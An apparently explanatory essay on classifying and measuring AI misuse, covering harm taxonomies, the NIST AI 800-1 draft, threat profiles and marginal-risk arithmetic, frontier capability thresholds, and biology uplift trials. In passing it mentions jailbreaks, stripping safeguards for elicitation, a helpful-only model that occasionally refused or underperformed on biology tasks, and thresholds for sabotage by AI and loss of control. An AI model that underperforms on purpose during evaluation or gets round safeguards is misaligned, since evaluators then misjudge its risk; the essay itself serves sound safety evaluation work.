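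Overlap between misuse categories does no harm in a policy, because one breach is enough to close an account. Anthropic's rules, for example, cover impersonation under disinformation, under deceptive campaigns and, where it involves candidates or election officials, under democratic processes. Anyone who used those headings to count incidents could count a single impersonation of a candidate three times.

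Policies also include rules that protect the company's business or its systems. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic lists jailbreaking under abuse of its platform, alongside stolen payment cards. These rules may be reasonable, but a researcher who borrows a policy's headings has to decide which of them describe misuse.

A policy's headings can change while its rules stay the same. Google says in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it recategorised the prohibited behaviours without adding policies or changing enforcement. An analyst counting violations by heading might have seen the figures change suddenly even though users were behaving as before.

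### Merged lists

Several groups have tried to combine existing lists into one. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* has 25 categories of harmful content, which its researchers drew from published research, datasets, standards and existing filters. The framework lists attack techniques separately. Sixteen of the 25 content categories are in one group, "Safety Harms and Toxicity", which includes profanity as well as terrorism and child abuse.

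In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort harmful output into 15 categories with 57 subcategories. Their sources include the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST's profile, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They kept categories that appeared repeatedly and merged near-duplicates. This method filters out one organisation's peculiar concerns, but also harms that only one organisation has noticed so far. For example, Anthropic now forbids planting misleading material on the web to influence AI systems' answers, but none of the 57 subcategories specifically covers this.

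*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides threats into nine domains so that companies can estimate their financial exposure. Its "Misuse" domain groups prompt injection and jailbreaking with deepfakes and disinformation. This combines attacks on a system with harmful uses of it, which often need different responses, though the grouping may be adequate for financial estimates.

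Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported in 2025 and found that all of them fitted, with 81 (61%) going into the Misuse domain. Full coverage is weak evidence that a list is good, because a list with a single category called "harm" would also cover every incident. A domain as broad as Misuse also gives an investigator little idea of what to do next.

The lists compare as follows. The third column gives examples of missing or unnamed subjects and is not exhaustive.

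| List | Covers | Omits or does not name | Treats as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Tactics and goals in reported cases | Biological and chemical weapons as a goal | Theft of money and theft of information, as one goal |
| NIST | Twelve risks of generative AI, including accidents | Fraud, as a heading | Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI |
| OpenAI | Prohibited uses, including training rival models | Hate speech that involves no threat, harassment or violence | Fraud, spam and impersonation |
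| Anthropic | Fifteen universal prohibitions, then rules for high-risk uses | Defamation, among the universal prohibitions | Jailbreaking and evading payment, as platform abuse |
| Google | Four groups of prohibited activities | Weapons | Phishing and bypassing safety filters, as security |
| *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* | 25 categories of harmful content | Impersonation, as a category | Conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction |
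| Ma and colleagues | 15 categories of harmful output, with 57 subcategories | Social scoring and emotion recognition | All chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in one subcategory |
| Huwyler | Nine domains of threat to an organisation | Fraud and weapons, among the misuse sub-threats | Deepfakes and jailbreaks |

### Four tests for a category

A category is usable if annotators agree on which cases belong in it, somebody can detect the misuse it covers, it implies a response, and it separates mild cases from severe ones. Few categories do well on all four criteria.

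**Agreement.** If two trained annotators disagree about whether a conversation is harassment, a filter trained on their labels will learn that inconsistency. Simple percentage agreement obscures the problem when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of the same 1,000 conversations as fraud, but only 10 conversations are marked by both. They agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%, but on only 10 of the 30 that either of them marked.

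Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator marks 2% of conversations as fraud, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.961. With observed agreement of 0.98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Marchal and colleagues published no agreement figure for their tactics, so anyone adopting the list should have two people code a sample first. When the two disagree, the definition usually needs an extra rule, like the question about whether the person depicted is real.

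**Detection.** Cisco's researchers considered how feasible it was to detect each kind of content when they chose their 25 categories. Ma and colleagues paired every subcategory with existing software that classifies text or images. This approach is practical, but it can exclude harms that leave no trace in the content. Anthropic's rule on hacking, for example, forbids looking for weaknesses in a system without the owner's authorization but allows it with authorization, and the code may be identical in both cases. The company therefore runs a programme in which security researchers can apply for adjusted access.

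A category should help someone decide what to do. Two categories that always lead to the same action could be merged, and one that keeps leading to two different actions needs splitting. NIST puts intimate images of adults and sexual abuse material involving children under one risk, which is fine for a summary, but a company that must report the material involving children to the authorities needs two categories.

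A useful response may also come from outside the AI company. According to Zhang and colleagues, security threats more often lead to technical countermeasures, while addressing harms to people and society depends more on platform rules, cooperation between institutions, and legislation. Marchal and colleagues recommend teaching the public about manipulation tactics in advance, because many scams exploit people's trust rather than a flaw in the model.

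Categories used to set priorities need to separate misuses by severity. OpenAI's policy has a single line for all weapons, from conventional arms to nuclear ones. That line works as a prohibition, because the answer is no in every case, but as a category it would put a question about a hunting rifle in the same queue as a question about a pathogen. Anthropic's more detailed version has a separate line for altering biological or chemical agents to make them more lethal or harder to detect.

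Eticas, an auditing firm, sets numerical severity bands according to how a harm comes about. For leaks of personal data, its highest band starts at a 60% leak rate if the user typed the data in, but at 30% if the model memorised it in training, because the people affected would not know they were exposed. Eticas calls these thresholds a first attempt, but it seems right to me that severity often depends on how a harm happens as well as on its category.

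### Few broad categories or many narrow ones

The tests conflict on how broad a category should be. Annotators agree more easily on broad categories, and each one collects enough examples to train a filter or calculate a rate. Narrow categories make it clearer which response is appropriate and better separate misuse by severity.

Each added category creates new boundaries to argue about. With *n* categories, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that an annotator could confuse, which is 6 pairs for Google's four groups, 105 for the 15 categories in *HarmProfile* and 1,596 for its 57 subcategories. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, such as animal cruelty and trademark misuse. But phishing, financial scams, impersonation and spam are similar, and a tired annotator with 400 conversations to label will not check four definitions every time.

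More categories also require more testing. At 100 test prompts each, 15 categories need 1,500 prompts and 57 subcategories need 5,700. Figures for rare categories are then unreliable. For example, civil unrest, one of the goals in Marchal and colleagues' count, has only one entry.

Broad averages hide important differences between misuse categories. Ma and colleagues scored the harmful output of 23 models from 0 to 1. Each score averaged an automated severity score and the rate at which a judging model picked the output as more harmful than a rival's. One model, GLM-5.1, scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanising language. A single safety score would have hidden this gap, and the model's developer would not have known which category to work on first.

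Even those results are narrow, because the main experiment used one subcategory to represent each of the 15 categories, and only nine models were tested on all 57 subcategories. A good result for "Fraud & Deception" might therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles forged documents or market manipulation, which are in the same category.

The usual compromise is a list with two levels. Annotators choose a narrow label where they can and a broad one otherwise, and published figures use the broad level. I think this is the best default for a company of any size. A small team could start with about ten broad categories and split one only when its cases begin to need different responses. But each potentially catastrophic type of misuse, such as biological weapons, should have its own category from the beginning, even if it stays empty for years.

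### One phone call under four lists

The call to the accounts clerk looks like an easy case, since everybody would call it fraud. These four lists still give different answers:

| List | Where the call belongs | What shares that label |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Tactic: impersonation. Goal: scam and fraud | By tactic, fake politicians; by goal, forged documents and fake investment adverts |
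| NIST | Information integrity, or information security if the coder sees the call as phishing | Disinformation campaigns, or malware and attacks on AI |
| OpenAI | Fraud and impersonation, and also use of a person's voice without consent | Spam, and facial recognition databases |
| Ma and colleagues | Impersonation, under harassment and defamation, or financial scam, under fraud and deception | Defamation, or phishing and forgery |

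Marchal and colleagues' scheme classifies the call best, because it records the tactic and the goal separately. One of its named strategies is imitating a senior colleague or a loved one to steal money. Their dataset includes a similar but larger case, in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with several imitated co-workers.

Under NIST's profile, a coder who chose information integrity would group the theft with disinformation, and a bank looking for fraud figures would not find it. With the categories in *HarmProfile*, one coder might reasonably choose impersonation and another financial scam. If a company counted only financial scams as fraud, its fraud rate would depend on which coder labelled the cases.

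The case correctly falls under two categories in OpenAI's policy, because the director did not consent to the copying of his voice and the firm lost its money through deceit. Each category also matches something a different organisation can observe. The company that supplied the voice-cloning tool could have asked for proof of consent before copying anyone's voice, but it saw only a harmless sentence about an invoice. The bank saw a large first payment to an unfamiliar account but knew nothing about the voice.

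An incident record can avoid most of these problems by using several short fields instead of one label. For this call, the tactic is impersonation, the goal is fraud, the capability is voice cloning, the victims are the firm and its director, and the loss is £40,000. The fraud team can then search by goal and the engineers by capability. If the company later reorganises its headings, nobody has to reclassify the case.

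## Turning a category into a threat profile and a risk estimate

A category such as fraud defines what a developer should look for. To decide how concerned to be, the developer also needs a threat profile, which describes who might do what with the model, and then an estimate of the risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), the draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, has a procedure for both.

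### An unfinished guideline

The first draft of NIST AI 800-1 appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. NIST took comments on the second until March 15, 2025, and its public pages show no final version. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists a "Second Public Draft". Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a policy tracker entry, lists the consultation as still in processing. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented slides on its AI work that list AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not AI 800-1.

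The draft cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its mandate, but President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft came out. The Institute has since changed its name twice. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it now makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

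Some of the work has continued under other titles. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to draw on the draft for a set of security controls for AI systems. NIST also opened a separate draft, on measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities, for comment until February 22, 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). AI 800-1 itself is best treated as a voluntary procedure that many outsiders have reviewed.

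It has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of planned deployments.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

The developer is meant to work through this list repeatedly, using misuse found after release to revise the threat profiles written before release. The threat profile and the first risk estimate are both part of the first objective, which starts before the developer trains the model.

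### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Before training, the developer has no model to test, so it looks at "proxy models", meaning models already in use that probably have similar abilities. Suppose a company plans a speech model that can hold a live telephone conversation in any voice, given a short sample. Its best proxies are widely used speech models that researchers have studied. The company would collect evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for the harmful task, and whether their safeguards work.

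Less similar models can also be informative. If fraudsters already succeed with a cruder voice model, the company should plan to test for fraud even if it has no other reason to expect it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests giving outside experts early versions of the model during training, so they can look for misuses the staff have missed.

These forecasts are unreliable, as the guideline acknowledges. More data, computing power and parameters often improve a model, but they are poor predictors of which dangerous abilities will appear. The proxies also become outdated quickly, so a company that forecasts from last year's models may greatly underestimate the one it is about to build. When a forecast is uncertain and the worst outcomes in its range would require stronger protection, the recommended response is to test more often during training and expand the planned safeguards. The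 company should also record which proxies it used and how it expected the new model to differ, so that people can check the forecast later.

### Writing the threat profile

The guideline's glossary gives a threat profile four parts: the malicious task, the actor, the way the actor could use the model, and the mechanism by which harm follows. For the speech model, one profile might look like this:

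| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small group of fraudsters with ordinary computer skills and no technical training |
| Task | Persuade an older person that a grandchild is in trouble and needs money today |
| Way of using the model | Imitate the grandchild's voice in a telephone call |
| Mechanism of harm | The victim sends money that the bank cannot recover |

A profile should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Criminals may use the model for fraud" is too vague, because no one could estimate how often it will happen or recognise evidence against it. The profile above can be checked against police reports, bank records and collections of cases such as the one by Marchal and colleagues.

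The developer then breaks the task into steps and asks which ones the model makes easier. The fraudsters have to find a victim, obtain a recording of the grandchild, produce the voice, keep up the conversation, receive the money and move it where it can't be recovered. The model helps a great deal with the voice and the conversation but little with the last two steps. If banks are good at closing the accounts that receive stolen money, losses may grow much less than one would expect from the quality of the voice.

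One capability can need several profiles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of software that finds vulnerabilities automatically, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently. Voice cloning would need a separate profile for a man who imitates his former partner's new boyfriend to frighten her. He makes one call, wants no money, and already knows where she lives, so almost nothing in the fraud profile applies to him.

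Whoever writes the profiles decides, in effect, what the company will test for. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, argued in its comments on the second draft that developers should consult independent experts at this stage, because employees have an interest in how the assessment turns out. It accepted that some profiles rest on information too sensitive to share freely. It also asked NIST to say that "experts" includes social scientists, who know more than engineers about how rogue actors behave or how intimate images made without consent usually spread. The draft mentions expert opinion as one source for profiles but does not recommend that these experts be independent, although it does recommend independence for the teams that attack a model's safeguards. The criticism seems right, because every part of the fraud profile except how the model is used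 is a matter of criminology or banking.

### Estimating likelihood and impact

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. With fraud this can be done in money:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

All the figures in the next table are invented. They cover one year, and each successful fraud costs the victim $5,000. "Older tools" means what fraudsters had before the current generation of voice models, and "rival models" means what they could get from other companies if the new model did not exist.

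| Tools available to fraudsters | Attempts | Success rate | Successful frauds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools only | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $0.5 million |
| Older tools and rival models | 25,000 | 1.4% | 350 | $1.75 million |
| Older tools, rival models and the new model | 30,000 | 1.5% | 450 | $2.25 million |

The losses are $1.75 million higher than they would be with only older tools available, and $0.5 million higher than they would be with the rival models already available. Both figures are correct, but if a company publishes only one, readers may not notice that it chose which baseline to use.

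The numbers in the first two columns depend on different factors. The number of attempts depends on how many people are willing to commit this fraud and how much the model lowers the cost of each call. The success rate depends on how convincing the voice is and on defences unrelated to AI, such as a bank that delays large payments or a family that has agreed on a password. Under the guideline, developers should count such defences and revise the estimate when the defences get better or worse.

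Compared with older tools, tripling the attempts at the old success rate would add $1 million, and raising the success rate without adding attempts would add $0.25 million. The remaining $0.5 million of the increase comes from the extra calls also succeeding more often. In this invented case, the number of calls matters more than the realism of the voice, so the company would reduce the risk more by limiting how many calls an account can make than by making the voice slightly less lifelike.

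The smaller figure is also much less certain than the larger one. Suppose the company's estimate of total losses with the new model, $2.25 million, could be off by 10% either way, and the other two totals are exact. The added loss is then between about $1.5 million and $2 million compared with older tools, and between $0.275 million and $0.725 million compared with rival models, an error of 45% in either direction. In practice the rival total would be uncertain too. For this reason the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends stating where an estimate is uncertain or sensitive to its assumptions, and comparing old predictions with what happened after similar models came out.

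### The dispute over marginal risk

The second draft applies only to marginal risk, and it counts existing AI models among the tools people could use without the new model. So it recommends comparing the new model with rival models, which gives $0.5 million for the invented case. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes from the first draft.

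There is a good argument for this, because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what its decision will change. If it holds the model back, fraudsters will use rival models and victims will still lose $1.75 million, while people with legitimate uses for the model, such as those who have lost their voices to illness, will go without it. Attributing the whole $2.25 million to the model would also lead the company to spend money on safeguards that prevent very little.

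The main objection is that every developer can excuse its own model by citing the others. Suppose the rival models are in fact a single model from one competitor, and that the two companies' models are equally useful to fraudsters. Either model alone brings losses to $1.75 million, and both together bring them to $2.25 million. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would prevent just $0.5 million in losses. But if both withdrew, losses would fall by $1.75 million, to $0.5 million. That is $0.75 million more than the two companies' figures combined.

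The problem gets worse with more competitors. If ten companies sell models that are perfect substitutes, each can show that its own marginal risk is zero, however much fraud the ten models together make possible.

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint effect in game theory, averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could have arrived. Here a model adds $1.25 million if it arrives first and $0.5 million if it arrives second. Each company's share is the average, $0.875 million, and the two shares add up to the full $1.75 million. This division is fairer, but it is not a guide to what either company should do, because withdrawing one model still prevents only $0.5 million.

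A related problem is that the baseline moves. A company might refuse to release any model that adds more than $0.6 million in losses. If it releases four models in a row, each adding $0.5 million to what was possible just before its release, losses rise by $2 million even though every release stayed within the limit.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure for a single release, but it is a bad one for setting industry-wide rules, because a regulator can change what all the companies do at once. The relevant comparison for those rules is with older tools. The baseline is also less fixed than the argument for release assumes. A competitor may improve its safeguards or withdraw its model next month, and a model that reliably refuses to help fraudsters shouldn't count as a tool they have. Published weights stay in the baseline because nobody can recall them. A sensible risk assessment would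 give both figures and name the rival tools it assumes, so that others can recalculate the marginal risk when those tools change.

### What the public comments changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST lists four changes besides the emphasis on marginal risk: an appendix on methods for measuring misuse risk, two more appendices, one on chemical and biological risk and one on cyber risk, revisions to make the guideline useful to developers of open models, and advice for other companies in the supply chain. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, has said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

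Other commenters got less of what they asked for. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. The second draft partly does this, through its specialised appendices and its advice that companies adapting a model should consider the risks of their own deployment. The comments also asked for a way to report incidents, and the second draft recommends sharing verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other developers. They also raised misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, which none of the practices under the seven objectives specifically addresses. This omission matters more now than it did in 2024 because agents are much more widely used.

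Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, praised the first draft for acknowledging difficulties, including that of profiling malicious actors. The second draft still lists this difficulty and explains that a company may lack the time, equipment or specialist knowledge that a real attacker has, and that a fully realistic test may be too dangerous or unethical to run.

The Center for Democracy & Technology called the second draft "a marked improvement" and credited NIST with adopting several points from its earlier comments. It still wanted each recommended document to have a stated purpose, because internal records need a different form from public ones. It also wanted more attention to users' privacy when companies monitor for misuse. NIST has not published another draft, so it has not revised the text in response to these requests.

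The most consequential request may be for risk thresholds, which the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put first among five proposed changes. Under the draft, a developer should compare risk with its own "risk tolerances" and leave a margin of safety, larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. The draft sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow every step, arrive at the same $0.5 million risk estimate, and make opposite decisions.

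### Capability thresholds

The largest developers have set their own thresholds, but mostly for what a model can do rather than how much harm it is expected to cause, because the fraud calculation is unreliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, and no record of past attacks could show which figure is right. A developer can at least try to test, however, whether the model can guide a novice through a particular piece of laboratory work.

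A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or other action. It usually includes a threat profile. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help to a novice (someone with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This definition specifies the actor, the task and the baseline. Fixing the date stops the baseline from rising with each release. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds for cyber-attacks.

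Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. The policy has two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. One covers helping people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and the other helping more capable groups produce new ones. The remaining thresholds cover automated research and sabotage by AI systems, which are not mainly about misuse.

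The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation, where a model could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The levels refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, so the definition covers marginal risk, but it does not give a date for the baseline against which the additional harm is measured.

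The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most capable models. They always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Providers define their own tiers of risk and have to explain why a given tier is acceptable.

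| Document | Misuse with its own threshold or mandatory assessment | What happens to other misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks | Usage policies cover fraud, political manipulation, harassment and sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Chemical and biological weapons | The usage policy covers the rest, including cyber-attacks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation | The prohibited use policy covers fraud, harassment and sexual material |
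| EU Code, July 2025 | The same three as Google DeepMind | The provider must consider whether other risks are also systemic |

Developers revise these documents often, so a threshold should always be quoted with its date.

OpenAI is the most explicit about why it excludes some risks. It sets a threshold only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Voice-cloning fraud, at $2.25 million a year, falls far short of that. An earlier version of the framework tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed it, saying it did not fit the criteria, and now handles political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind and the EU reached the opposite conclusion on much the same subject.

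Fraud would make a poor threshold for another reason. Any model that writes fluent English can help a fraudster, so every serious developer passed that threshold years ago, and passing it again would trigger nothing useful. The daily work of closing accounts and warning banks is what limits fraud. A company that forbids sexual images of children at any level of capability has no need to wait for a threshold. The EU Code does ask providers to consider such images, and intimate images made without consent, when they look for other systemic risks.

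However, the severity test tends to assess events one at a time, so misuse that costs each victim $5,000 will never look like a catastrophe, even if there are millions of victims. A developer that relies on these frameworks alone would have no figure for the harm its model does most often.

The four documents also differ in how they account for what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the overall risk has changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do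 by itself from what it thinks all developers should do, partly because if a cautious company stops alone, less cautious ones may end up leading AI development.

These are reasonable descriptions of the problem, but they also give each company a way to avoid it. The EU's answer is the strongest of the four, because the duties in the AI Act apply to every provider of such models on the European market, whether or not it signs the Code. But a provider that sets its own tiers still has to show which tier its model belongs in, which requires evidence of how much the model helps a real person.

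## Measuring what a model adds to a misuser's abilities

Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance on a task when they have the model. To measure it directly, researchers set the same task to people who have the model and similar people who don't, then compare the results. For biological weapons, they also need a harmless substitute for the real task. These trials are slow and expensive, so developers start with cheaper tests and sometimes run no others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art.

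### From question sets to controlled trials

The cheapest way to test a model is with a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, some with images. A computer marks the answers, so a developer can repeat the test on every version of a model.

Automated tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, are harder because the model has to use tools and complete several steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a collection of such tasks in biology, and leading models already match or exceed human experts on it.

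In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's experts rate this help from 0, meaning nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

The most expensive test is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and graders compare the results without knowing which group each came from.

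| Test | If the model does badly | If the model does well |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | It probably lacks knowledge that the harmful task needs | It has the knowledge, but may not be able to get a beginner through the task |
| Automated tasks | It probably can't do these steps alone, though it might help a person do them | It can do these steps under the test's conditions |
| Expert probing | These experts found little use for it, though a beginner might find more | Experts believe it would help, but nobody has measured whether it does |
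| Controlled trial | Any benefit to these people on this task was too small for the trial to detect | It helps people like these with this task |

Cheap tests are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it, because they measure something necessary but not sufficient for harm. Drivers need to know the rules of the road, for example, but knowing them doesn't show that someone can park. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm.

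Leading models now rarely fail the tests that are easiest to run, so these tests rule out very little. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. Yet the biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether such a model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and applies safeguards as if it could. That is a reasonable response to a high score on an easily run test, as long as nobody later cites the safeguards as proof that the model is dangerous.

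### Getting the model's best performance

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. This work, called elicitation, is done through better instructions, suitable tools, more time or repeated attempts.

Testers usually reduce or remove the safeguards first, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to. The developer needs to know how much the model would help a misuser who found a jailbreak or stole the weights, which is a separate question from how well the safeguards work.

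In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. To test the model's biological and chemical abilities, Anthropic used several versions, including a "helpful-only" one with its safeguards against harmful requests removed. For the automated tests, staff studied the model's failures, rewrote their prompts to address them, and reported the highest score any version achieved. Even a helpful-only model may refuse or underperform, as the one for Mythos 5.1 occasionally did on dual-use or harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

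How testers count refusals can change a score considerably. If a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly, its score is 50% with refusals excluded and 30% with them counted as failures. *ABC-Bench* excluded refusals, whereas *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted them as zeros on one long virology task. Excluding refusals gives a better estimate of the model's ability, while counting them is closer to the experience of a user who gives up when the model refuses.

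The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65% is more relevant for a hacker who can see immediately whether an attack has worked, while the 10% is more relevant for someone following laboratory instructions who loses a month with every failure.

### Uplift and the size of a trial

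Researchers express uplift as a difference or a ratio:

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

Suppose 2 out of 20 people complete a task using only a search engine, and 4 out of another 20 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points if measured as the difference between the two success rates, and 2 if measured as their ratio.

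Ratios can mislead when success is rare. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it, as does one that raises it from 20% to 80%, but if 1,000 people try, the first model adds 3 successes and the second adds 600. Anyone estimating risk from a threat profile needs the success rates with and without the model, not just their ratio.

Four successes against two could also easily be luck. With *n* people in each group and success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

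(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

With 20 people per group, the interval runs from −12 to +32 points, so the model might make people worse at the task or might add up to 32 successes for every 100 people who try. With 200 people per group and the same success rates, the interval is +3 to +17 points, so the model probably helps. Using ten times as many people makes the interval only about three times narrower. A report of "no significant uplift" from a trial with 20 people per group is therefore weak evidence of safety.

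As with a risk estimate, the result also depends on the baseline, which in a trial is the set of tools the comparison group may use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, instead compares an early version of the company's Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, on how well each helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

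### Trials in biology

The largest trial of novices doing physical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

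Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

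The details suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their results are good evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but not against a useful one.

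Tests of computer-based work with many of the same models had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and their team tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming and longer tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

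Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure appears to be a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The ratio of the accuracy rates, 17% with AI and 5% without, is about 3.4, which is still a large improvement. On the virology questions, novices with AI scored 0.277 and experts without it scored 0.222, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one long task, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers suspect that much of AI's benefit would have come from finding the paper, but they had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

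*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 527 non-experts were asked to plan fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Before a model's release, the team, mostly from Amazon, compared it with an ordinary search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

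The trial compared people who planned with the model from the start to people who planned without it. It also compared plans that people had written without the model to the same people's revisions with it. Uplift counted as "material" only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of a scoring scale. The researchers set these rules before collecting data, so they could not choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

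Specialists rated at least some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. A company that relied on the quality of the instruction would have flagged all four. But with about 45 people per group and a strict requirement to pass both comparisons, the test could miss fields where the model did help. Amazon changed the model's training and filters after the trial, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

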